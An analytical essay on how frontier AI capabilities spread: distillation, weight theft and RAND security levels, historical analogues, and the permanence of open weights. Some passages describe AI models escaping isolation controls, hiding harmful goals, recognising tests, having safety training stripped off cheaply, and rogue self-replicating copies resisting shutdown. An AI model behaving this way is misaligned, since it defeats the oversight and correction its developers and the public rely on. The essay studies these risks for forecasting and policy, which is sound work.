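The short lag alone doesn't show how much distillation contributed. An open-weight model was only 71 days behind in July 2024, before the campaigns that the agencies describe, but it came from Meta, which had far more compute than DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own inventions also suggest that distillation doesn't explain everything, since they made V3 efficient before R1's reasoning training began.

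The clearest test of how much open-weight models depend on distillation would be for closed developers to block it. If open-weight models then fell steadily further behind, distillation must have been a major reason they had kept close. A scenario that assumes effective blocking should therefore lengthen the lag, perhaps towards the 22 months that a tenfold compute gap implies. It should still assume that followers can learn from open models such as R1, whose full reasoning anyone can collect without an account at an American company.

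## Theft of model weights in scenarios

A company that replicates a rival's model needs chips, engineers and months of work, even if it copies much of the method. A thief who takes the weights gets the same model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and less than half a cent per thousand tokens for running such a model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture (the structure the weights fit into), but this is harder to protect than the weights and may be possible to infer from them.

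Theft lets a scenario author bring one lagging country close to the frontier on a chosen date without giving new capabilities to the public, criminals or other states. It also gives the victim's government a reason to retaliate.

### The theft of Agent-2

*AI 2027* relies on such a theft to keep China in the race. During 2026, China concentrates its chips in one national project led by a fictional company, DeepCent, but its models are too weak for it to keep up on algorithms. Chinese spies already steal research ideas from OpenBrain, the fictional American leader. The weights are much harder to steal, and the spies may succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China's leaders can steal OpenBrain's current model, Agent-1, or wait for a better one, which OpenBrain may protect too well by then.

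In AI 2027, China waits to steal OpenBrain's weights until the company has a more advanced model. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the speed of its algorithmic progress. The company keeps the model private, partly because tests suggest that it could survive and copy itself if it escaped. China steals the weights in February, even though an AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network detects an unusual transfer.

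The American president then authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little immediate damage because China has cut its computers off from outside networks. Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, and both countries reposition forces around Taiwan. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but has spent too little on infiltrating the right places.

China is about six months behind before the theft and two to three months behind for the rest of 2027. It doesn't catch up fully because DeepCent has to get the stolen model running efficiently while OpenBrain is already building Agent-3. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* uses the same theft to advance a Chinese company that is more than six months behind several American ones.

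### Five classes of attacker, five levels of security

RAND offers a way to judge how plausible such a theft is. It drew on interviews with 32 experts to sort attackers into five classes by their resources, and defined a security level to match each class. A company at level 3 should usually stop attackers in class 3 and below. The budgets in the table come from *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027* that builds on RAND's levels.

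| Level | Strongest attackers it should usually stop | Attackers' budget | Examples of added defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | Up to $1,000 | Standard cloud security, multifactor login |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000 | Weights only on monitored servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Few people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy |
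| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Data centres cut off from outside networks, strictly separated teams |

Level 2 does not protect against insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. Level 3 adds defences against insiders, which also help against outsiders because a hacker who takes over an employee's account can do whatever that employee can. Intelligence agencies around the world carry out more than 100 class 4 operations a year, so such an attack on a leading AI company would not be unusual.

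Even a high security level does not guarantee that model weights stay safe for many years. Dean requires each level to have a 95% chance of stopping an attempt by the matching class of attacker. At those odds, a company that faced ten independent attempts would have about a 60% chance of stopping them all.

### Why China steals only one model

Dean gives each company separate security levels for weights and for algorithmic secrets. The weights level is the strongest class of attacker the company could stop from taking its frontier weights within two months. The secrets level is the strongest class of attacker it could keep from obtaining more than one kilobyte of the most useful ten kilobytes of ideas from the past month.

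| OpenBrain | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights, in terabytes | 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Weights security level | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Secrets security level | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| People with access to the main secrets | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, people leaking to China | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Large files are easier to protect because they take longer to send. Copying ten terabytes in two months requires an average of only about two megabytes a second, which is slower than many home internet connections. A limit on outgoing data therefore has to be very strict and cover every outgoing connection. After the theft, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres. A similar theft of Agent-3 would then take more than three months, by which time OpenBrain would have moved on from that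 model. American intelligence agencies expect to notice the preparations for any larger operation. China also has less to gain from a second theft when it is only two or three months behind.

When they wrote the story, the authors nevertheless thought a second theft was about as likely as not, and critics think repeated theft is more likely. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that weights compress well enough to increase the risk of theft, so a large file offers less protection than the plot assumes. Frontier models may also be smaller than the forecast's ten terabytes if developers rely more on reinforcement learning than on size.

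OpenBrain's security goes from level 3 to level 5 in a year, faster than the forecast's own experts expected. Ten participants in a January 2025 poll put the chance that a cluster as large as OpenAI's planned Stargate would reach level 5 before 2028 at 41.5%. Dean adjusted this upwards because progress in the scenario is unusually fast and the government is heavily involved. In an earlier poll of 27 people at an AI security workshop, 15 disagreed that a government with a budget of over $100 billion could secure one project to that level in under six months. People who attend such workshops may worry about security more than most, but a scenario based on their estimates would probably have China steal Agent-3 as well, which would shrink the American lead and make it harder to slow down for safety.

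Critics also argue that China could copy the models through their outputs, without a break-in. This objection is strong for the models OpenBrain sells but weaker for Agent-3, which outsiders can't query because OpenBrain at first uses it only internally. A developer that keeps its best model private to prevent distillation makes stealing it more attractive.

### Stealing ideas

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought the theft of algorithmic secrets was a more urgent danger than the theft of weights. *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, contends that GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the recipe behind them. The recipe for the next generation, however, could be as valuable as having ten to a hundred times more compute. The essay concludes that companies had to protect their algorithmic secrets years before their weights.

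In Aschenbrenner's worst case, a rival steals the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, which is close to the plot of *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner expected any American lead to vanish, while OpenBrain, the leading American company in *AI 2027*, keeps a lead of two to three months. This difference may not matter much for safety, because he argues that a lead of one to two years leaves a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, but one to two months leaves none.

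Situational Awareness also predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, but could get years ahead if they kept them secret. Reinforcement learning was among the techniques Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect. DeepSeek's R1, which relied on it, came out about four months after OpenAI's o1. This suggests that keeping the technique secret would have given American companies a lead of months rather than years, although leaks may have helped DeepSeek.

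RAND has since extended its framework to algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who obtained a year's worth of insights could match a rival that lacked those insights but had almost three times as many chips.

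Ideas are harder to contain than weights because they are small and exist in many places, including code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. An employee can give one away in a casual conversation or a conference talk. Dean estimates that stealing secrets requires about a million times less data than stealing weights, though the example given, one kilobyte against two terabytes a month, implies a factor of two billion. At either ratio, limits on outgoing data that might protect weights are useless for ideas.

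The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people know all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for insights, parallel to those for weights. The lowest two are mostly ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal classification of data and a programme to detect insider threats. At the top two, a company may need shielded facilities, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Researchers who can't discuss their work freely will probably make slower progress, so a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. However, stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

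Russia regularly takes algorithmic secrets in *AI 2027* but gets little from them because it has no large AI project of its own.

### What has leaked so far

By 2024, RAND knew of one permanent leak of a model among the best of its day, and of a second that arguably qualifies. The clear case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta was sharing with approved researchers when its weights appeared online in March 2023. The other is a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024. Both leaks made the weights public, unlike a theft in which a state secretly takes a model for its own use.

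The best-known prosecution for stealing AI secrets involved chip technology, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, took hundreds of confidential documents to build a start-up in China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

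That August the judge overturned the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found that it did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding was sentenced in September to one day less than a year. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network and that Ding is appealing. In 2024 Aschenbrenner had called this case probably the tip of the iceberg. The case shows that one employee could remove a great deal of confidential material, but it is poor evidence of a capable state campaign.

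As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Participants in Dean's polls gave slightly less than a 50% chance that the American government would discover such a theft within a month.

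Outside estimates suggest that companies could not reliably stop a determined state. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024 and thought Google might be at level 3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an undated forum post, places most AI companies at level 2 or 3 and estimates that level 5 could take five years of research and development. A company's own models can also threaten its security. OpenAI reported that in July 2026, during a security test, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into its internal research infrastructure.

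### What a stolen model is worth

A stolen model is worth more when the models a thief can download for free are less capable. If open-weight models are four months behind the best model on public sale, a state that steals that model gains at most four months, minus setup time. For this reason, Banerjee doubts in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that other governments would pay much for a stolen model, although some might pay over $100 million. Selling access to the public would also be unprofitable, since the original developer could usually serve the model more cheaply.

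A lead of four or five months can still be valuable if the stolen model has a dangerous new ability. Someone who stole Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could have automated complete attacks on software about five months before GLM-5.3 made that possible for anyone able to run it.

A private model is worth more to a thief than a released one. If open-weight models trail the best released models by four months, and a developer has kept a model private for three, a thief who would otherwise use open-weight models gains seven months by stealing it. A model that speeds up AI research could be worth more still, because the thief keeps the research results after the model is out of date. If Agent-2 tripled a thief's algorithmic progress, as it does OpenBrain's, six months of work with it would yield as much progress as 18 months without it. The gain would be smaller for a thief with less compute,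 because experiments also take compute. Even so, Banerjee argues that such a theft could make it dramatically easier for a lagging country to get ahead.

A short lag also gives companies less reason to protect their weights. Dean expected DeepSeek's success to make security less of a priority for American companies during 2025. That would be reasonable for models that rivals will soon match, but a company that waits to improve its security until it has an automated researcher may not have time to reach level 5.

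### Is theft the main route?

Aschenbrenner thought that poorly protected algorithmic secrets were probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. Public evidence up to December 2026 points more to replication and open release.

| | Open release | Theft of weights | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record so far | Frequent, usually two to ten months behind the best public closed models | One or two leaks, no confirmed theft by a state | Frequent, including several reasoning models within months of o1 |
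| Who gains | Anyone with the hardware, or the money to pay a host | Usually one state or group | Developers with enough compute and skilled staff |
| Time from the start of the attempt | Immediate once the developer publishes | Possibly hours to copy, after years of infiltration | Months |
| Access to unreleased models | Only if the developer publishes them | Yes | No direct access, though rivals may discover the same methods |

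Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that Chinese progress rests solely on theft. Toner called Chinese scientists innovative but warned that American companies were vulnerable to hackers and insiders. Toner's account fits 2026 better than a scenario in which China can keep up only by stealing. Dean expected China to start merging its AI companies into a single national project around mid-2026, but that autumn Moonshot AI and Z.ai were still publishing rival models.

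Theft could matter more if the leaders stopped selling their best models and progress accelerated. Outsiders would have no weights to download and no outputs to copy, and replication might take too long to matter. Theft would then be the fastest way for a rival to catch up, and probably the only way to obtain the leader's actual model. In the workshop poll that Dean cites, 21 of the 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. However, they were forecasting a single theft, which would not necessarily spread the model beyond the state that stole it. That state would have good reasons to keep the model secret, because publishing it would harm its diplomatic relations and the developer could probably recognise its own work.

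## How fast earlier technologies spread

Measurements of the lag between closed and open-weight models go back only a few years, a short record on which to base a scenario for 2030. Forecasters often get a longer record through reference-class reasoning, in which they collect similar past cases, see how long those took, and adjust for the differences.

Estimates of how fast earlier technologies spread depend heavily on the cases chosen. Factories took about 40 years to benefit from electric power, while criminals and spies needed only weeks to turn a leaked American hacking tool into worldwide attacks. Before treating either case as a precedent for AI, a forecaster needs to know whether the figure measures the time taken to get the technology or to put it to use, and what delayed later adopters.

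### Nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union followed in August 1949, Britain in October 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, 81 years after the first test. These dates show the spread of possession rather than use, as no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

Spies shortened the first gap. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. The historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without such help, so espionage saved perhaps two or three years. The Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium. Although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, Britain took almost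 six years to build a bomb after deciding to do so in January 1947.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history. In one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas, and that rivals would be too close behind to leave much time for safety work at the end of the project. That inference is fair for ideas, but someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product, whereas Fuchs could pass on only a description of the bomb.

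Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium, and several of the works propose controlling them in a similar way. The analogy is weaker than it looks because governments tightly restrict who may hold plutonium, while companies rent chips by the hour to ordinary customers.

### Encryption and leaked hacking tools

Strong encryption needed no scarce material. According to the forum post *Restricting dangerous research*, the US government had a near-monopoly on the best civilian cryptography until 1978, when three academics published RSA, a practical method for encrypting and signing messages. The government treated strong encryption as a munition, and by the early 1990s American companies could sell only weaker versions abroad. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that used RSA to encrypt e-mail, and copies soon left the country. Opponents of the export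 controls printed a working RSA program on T-shirts. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000.

Export controls didn't keep RSA from anyone who wanted it, but they did weaken the encryption ordinary people used, because exported browsers came with keys short enough to break. Adoption was slow for other reasons too. Anyone could read the RSA paper in 1978, but PGP came 13 years later, when far more people had a computer and e-mail to protect. RSA is a poor guide to how easily AI models can be replicated, because a competent programmer could implement it in an afternoon, while rebuilding a frontier model from a paper requires a large training run.

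EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers, is a better guide to what happens once a finished digital capability is public. The National Security Agency had reportedly kept it secret for about five years. Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool on 14 April, and on 12 May the WannaCry worm used it to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry. A second worm, NotPetya, followed in June.

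The global attack came only 28 days after EternalBlue was published, even though a fix already existed. However, EternalBlue was ready to use, while a model still needs hardware and someone to direct it. EternalBlue also became less useful as more computers installed the fix, whereas a capable model can look for new flaws and so stays useful after a vendor repairs one.

### Armed drones

American forces first fired missiles from a drone in combat in 2001. Almost a dozen states had armed drones around 2016, according to *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann). *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz) counts 18, with data up to 2019. *Armed Drone Proliferation* (Drone Wars UK, 2025) counts 48 by March 2025, including only large, reusable drones that can stay in the air for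 many hours. The counts use different definitions, but that probably can't explain a rise from 18 to 48.

According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, the United States and Israel used their dominance of the market to limit who could buy, until Iran, China and Turkey began to export. Of the 48 states, 23 made their first purchase from Turkey.

Some experts had expected much less of drones. Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two specialists in military technology, said in an interview (Gady 2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*) that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded. They argued that reliable drones were harder to develop than people had assumed, and that most countries lacked the communications to use them. Horowitz and colleagues had said that drones would not play a decisive role in wars between states. Azerbaijan ordered Turkish drones in June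 2020 and was using them against Armenia that autumn. Many reports credited the drones with a significant effect, though Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* suggests that Turkish contractors may have flown them.

The Gillis were right that drones are hard to make. Indonesia spent at least seven years developing its own drone, cancelled the project in 2022 and has since taken delivery of Turkish ones. They were also partly right that drones are hard to use. Jordan put its six Chinese drones up for sale, and in 2019 an American military report suggested that only one of Iraq's Chinese drones still worked. But countries that couldn't build drones could buy them, so the difficulty of copying the technology limited how many countries made drones much more than how many owned them.

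A Chinese company that publishes its model weights resembles Turkey as a drone exporter, except that it charges nothing for the download and can supply everyone at once. It also has less control over its users afterwards, because a downloaded model doesn't depend on its supplier the way a drone depends on spare parts and munitions.

### GPT-3

The closest precedent is the language model GPT-3. OpenAI announced it in May 2020 and kept its 175 billion weights private. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities report based on research from 2022, traces how other developers caught up.

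DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after GPT-3 came out, but didn't publish a paper about it for another year. Meta was the first to succeed in an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3. Its OPT-175B came out 23 months after GPT-3 and was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 benchmarks. Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved. In mid-November 2022, 30 months after GPT-3 came out, Cottier was 90% confident that there was still no model clearly better than GPT-3 that anyone could download immediately.

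The main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was compute, followed by expertise. Cottier estimates that the compute for GPT-3 cost $49 million, including experiments and failed attempts, and that Meta paid about $6 million for a similar model two years later. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers they needed, but had not realised how useful such a model would be or how predictably models improve with size. News of GPT-3's abilities therefore sped up other developers more than any other factor in the study. Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have made the same discovery about six months later, with a plausible range of one to 18 months.

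Running the models was much cheaper than building them. BLOOM, a similar model with downloadable weights, could produce 150 million words in a day for about $240 of compute.

Many of these estimates could be several times too high or too low, and all the cases come from one kind of model over about two years. Companies also had less reason to share their models then. Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models from other projects that came before OPT-175B, and none of their developers had made the weights widely available.

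### Why use spreads more slowly than possession

Economists usually measure how long countries take to start using a technology and how much they use it. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization paper covering 31 technologies and 139 countries, puts the average at 41 years and finds that developing economies use a technology about half as intensively as advanced ones.

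Those averages are probably too long for AI, because countries have adopted newer technologies faster. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones. Countries also ranked in much the same order from one technology to the next. If that holds for AI, free model weights won't by themselves make a country that was late to adopt computers an early adopter of AI.

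In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on the history of earlier technologies and expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, almost 40 years after Edison's first central power station. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

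*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, argues that AI's impact may be gradual only at first. An AI system that could itself reorganise a firm's work would avoid some of the delay that electricity faced. Figures from 2024 also come from much weaker models than those of 2026. The historical pattern is still a sensible starting point for predicting AI's spread in hospitals, courts and other institutions where mistakes have serious consequences and rules change slowly.

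Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption gives no reason to expect possession of capable models to spread slowly, and they don't claim that it does. They say that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and that the cost is insignificant for states and well-funded organisations, so they consider attempts to restrict AI to a few actors unworkable. A scenario author can accept their account of adoption and still assume that dangerous capabilities reach many people within months.

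### What makes some technologies spread faster

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concludes that governing a physical asset is very different from governing a nonphysical one. The cases here suggest that other features matter too, especially whether someone who has the capability wants to share it.

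| Case | What followers had to obtain | Skill and running cost | Reason to share | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments guard | Very high | Very weak | 4 years to the second state, 9 states after 81 years |
| RSA encryption | A published method | Low | Strong | Available at once, 13 years to PGP |
| EternalBlue | A file | Low | None for its makers, strong for the leakers | 28 days from leak to global attack |
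| Armed drones | Aircraft that exporters sell | Moderate | Strong for new exporters | About 18 states after 18 years, 48 after 24 |
| GPT-3 | Chips and engineers, or the weights | High to train, moderate to run | Weak at first | 7 months to a second developer, 23 to shared weights |

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli 2018) argues that weapons have become so complex that stolen designs no longer let a country catch up. The main obstacle it identifies is tacit know-how, which people learn by doing and rarely write down. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but a century later China was still struggling to match American fighter jets. A modern weapon has hundreds of thousands of components, and an impurity in one turbine blade can destroy an engine. Mauro Gilli told Gady that by 2019 China had spent more than $20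 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, and that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

Training a large model also takes tacit know-how, but less of it. Cottier estimated that a team of about four people, with two years of relevant experience between them and about $10 million for compute, could have replicated GPT-3. Frontier training has become more complicated since then, so the Gillis' argument may apply better to companies trying to build the next model, but it hardly applies to people who download a finished one.

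In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that adoption of a new military capability depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Expensive innovations favour rich states, while those that require deep reorganisation often favour newcomers with fewer habits to give up. Downloaded models are cheap to obtain, so Horowitz's theory suggests that organisational change will be the larger obstacle for many users. A small criminal group may therefore start using a new model sooner than a hospital that has to retrain its staff and satisfy a regulator.

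### An estimate for a new frontier capability

GPT-3 gives scenario authors a central range of seven to about 23 months between a closed developer announcing a new capability and anyone being able to download a model that has it. The low end assumes that the first developer to catch up publishes its model's weights, and the high end assumes that the public has to wait for a later developer. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after GPT-3, but it and other early followers kept their models closed, so researchers waited 23 months for Meta's.

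The other cases show how the lag could fall outside that range. A leak like that of EternalBlue could cut it to almost nothing at any time. If governments controlled chips as tightly as plutonium, the nuclear case suggests that even a second developer would need about four years to gain the capability, and there might be no public release at all. Chips are much easier to obtain than plutonium today, so estimates of the lag should rest mostly on the GPT-3 case.

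Recent lags for open-weight models have mostly been between 2 and 10 months, which overlaps only with the bottom of the 7-to-23-month range estimated from GPT-3. The geometric mean of that range is about 13 months, compared with about 4.5 months for the recent lags. An author who had relied on GPT-3 would therefore have expected open-weight models to take almost three times as long as they did.

Part of the error comes from treating GPT-3's followers as typical. They needed time to see that such a model was worth building, whereas many developers now watch every frontier release and start work at once. DeepSeek took about four months to follow o1. Followers can also learn from the outputs of closed models, and several of the followers nearest the frontier publish their weights. The author can improve the estimate by using only the seven-month figure and shortening it to account for these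 changes, but the estimate then rests mostly on the recent AI record.

The 18-month gap in the British government's Transformation Economy scenario is far longer than the lags of 2026 but shorter than the 23 months that researchers waited after GPT-3. The gap could become that long again if the companies able to match the frontier stopped publishing, even if they caught up as quickly as they do now.

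The author then needs a separate estimate of how long the capability will take to come into use. EternalBlue suggests that attackers can start within weeks if the model is easy to run and direct. Azerbaijan's drones suggest a few months where users need equipment and training. Earlier technologies suggest that ordinary use across an economy takes at least years and possibly decades. In a scenario for 2030, criminals could therefore be using a capability that most hospitals have not yet adopted.

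## Released weights that cannot be recalled

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August, because users have their own copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to explain why releasing weights is permanent.

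The argument against publishing very capable models rests largely on this permanence. It has four premises:

- Nobody can call back every copy of published weights.
- Nobody can correct a later-discovered flaw in every copy.
- Users can train the safeguards away.
- Someone will run an unsafe version and do serious harm with it.

### How solid the premises are

The claims about recall and correction are well established. Hosts can stop serving a model, which makes it much harder to obtain, but existing copies still work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, points out that the host of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once. A fix for an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to install it. If many products are built on the same few open models, one uncorrected flaw can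 make them all fail in the same way.

There is also strong evidence that users can remove safety training. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), one group removed it from a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for under $200 of compute, and another needed only about a hundred examples. Developers have tried to make safety training resist tampering, but Casper and colleagues know of no method that has withstood more than several hundred fine-tuning steps (each step is one adjustment of the weights) when other researchers tested it. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident, and Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss this.

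Some closed models have the same weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that researchers also removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and argues that restricting weights therefore does not solve the deeper problem. But OpenAI can check customers' training data or close the service.

People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues, so someone will almost certainly make an unsafe version of any popular model. Whether anyone does serious harm with it depends much more on the actor, who needs a motive and the hardware to run the model, and on whether the model is capable enough.

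The risk of disaster grows with the number of people who can run the model. If each of *n* independent users has a probability *p* of causing a disaster with it, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at one in 10,000, that is 0.03% for three users, 3% for 300 and 95% for 30,000. The value of *p* is invented, and real users aren't independent, but even a very small risk per user adds up to a large total risk when enough people can run the model.

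Tse and colleagues think well-resourced actors will do most of the misuse of the largest open models, because few others can run and fine-tune them. However, one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the modified version. Others could then use it without knowing how to fine-tune, though they would still need the hardware to run it or someone willing to host it.

### A misaligned model in many hands

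The same argument applies to a model that is itself misaligned. If researchers discover that a closed model has been hiding a harmful goal, its developer can stop serving it, keep a copy for study and train a replacement. In one ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain plans to do this with its misaligned model, Agent-4. A developer can do this only if it discovers the problem in time and is willing to lose the revenue.

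If the model's weights were public, its developer could only publish a warning and a corrected version. Careful users would switch, but others might not hear of the warning, might not believe it, or might prefer the old model because it was better at their work. One advantage of open weights is that users could try to correct the model themselves without waiting for the developer, but this would help only if they had a reliable way to remove the hidden goal.

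In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, Dickson argues that even excellent control measures at companies such as Anthropic would not prevent people who use open models with few or no controls from losing control of them.

Tse and colleagues omit loss of control from their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Z.ai has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the evidence is indeed thin, partly because earlier models were too weak to do much harm on their own. Their record is therefore limited evidence about more capable models. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Dario Amodei listed serious alignment problems among the dangers that may be greater with open models, but wanted tests of each model to settle the question.

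Tests can miss a hidden goal, and Tse and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If the goal comes to light a year after release, a developer can still withdraw a closed model. This is a good reason to demand stronger evidence of alignment before publishing weights than before releasing a closed model, even if open and closed models are equally likely to be misaligned.

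### AI systems that copy themselves

In the most extreme scenarios, AI systems copy themselves from computer to computer and keep running without an owner. METR called this the "rogue replication" threat model in 2024. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on METR's work, warns that shutting down servers or monitoring a developer's service would stop working once AI systems could reliably spread and overcome obstacles without human help. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that few exposed servers have suitable GPUs and that AISI has reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication. It also notes that there would be no single way to shut down a spreading population of AI systems.

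Open release makes such a scenario easier to start, because the system doesn't have to escape from a company first. In *Rogue Replication*, another author's variant of *AI 2027*, a company develops the first AI that can survive on its own in early 2026. The first wave of rogue systems comes about six months later, when a sufficiently capable model becomes open. Some people run it carelessly, while others deliberately send out copies with money and instructions to multiply.

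In this story, about 100,000 copies are running by November 2026. About 70% of them only try to earn money, 20% conduct cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals and 3% are destructive. Governments could eliminate them all only by shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much, so they focus on the most harmful copies and start monitoring computing. The number of copies reaches about a million in early 2027.

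No public sign of such a population had appeared by December 2026, so at least the story's dates were wrong. Its mechanism doesn't require a model with hidden goals, since most of the copies exist because people profit from them. A scenario author who uses it should explain who pays for the computing and why cloud companies keep accepting the money.

*What if Agent 4 breaks out*, a post by the same author, compares four other stories of escaped AI. In two, a powerful system escapes unnoticed. In another, "AI and Leviathan", weak systems spread first and everyone knows about them. Websites start to shut out bots, governments take control of computing infrastructure, and the escaped systems play only a minor part. Early escapes by weak models could therefore leave the world better prepared, although the author doubts this would be enough against superintelligence.

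A scenario exercise based on *AI 2027* ended badly even though the players had a clear warning. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a participant's account, describes how they agreed to unplug the servers internationally. This took a few months, by which time a very capable system was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed they had lost. The outcome reflects the players' beliefs about superintelligence and is not evidence about current open models. But any plan that relies on an international shutdown needs a realistic estimate of how long the shutdown would take.

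### Age, hardware and outside inspection

Kokotajlo's reply that much stronger systems will soon make open models unimportant also applies to rogue models. In the Rogue Replication variant, the escaped systems can improve themselves only through fine-tuning and better supporting software, so they stay well behind the leading companies. But when Agent-2's weights get out, Agent-2 quickly replaces most of the older rogue systems. Each model matters less as it ages, but newer releases or leaks keep renewing the rogue population.

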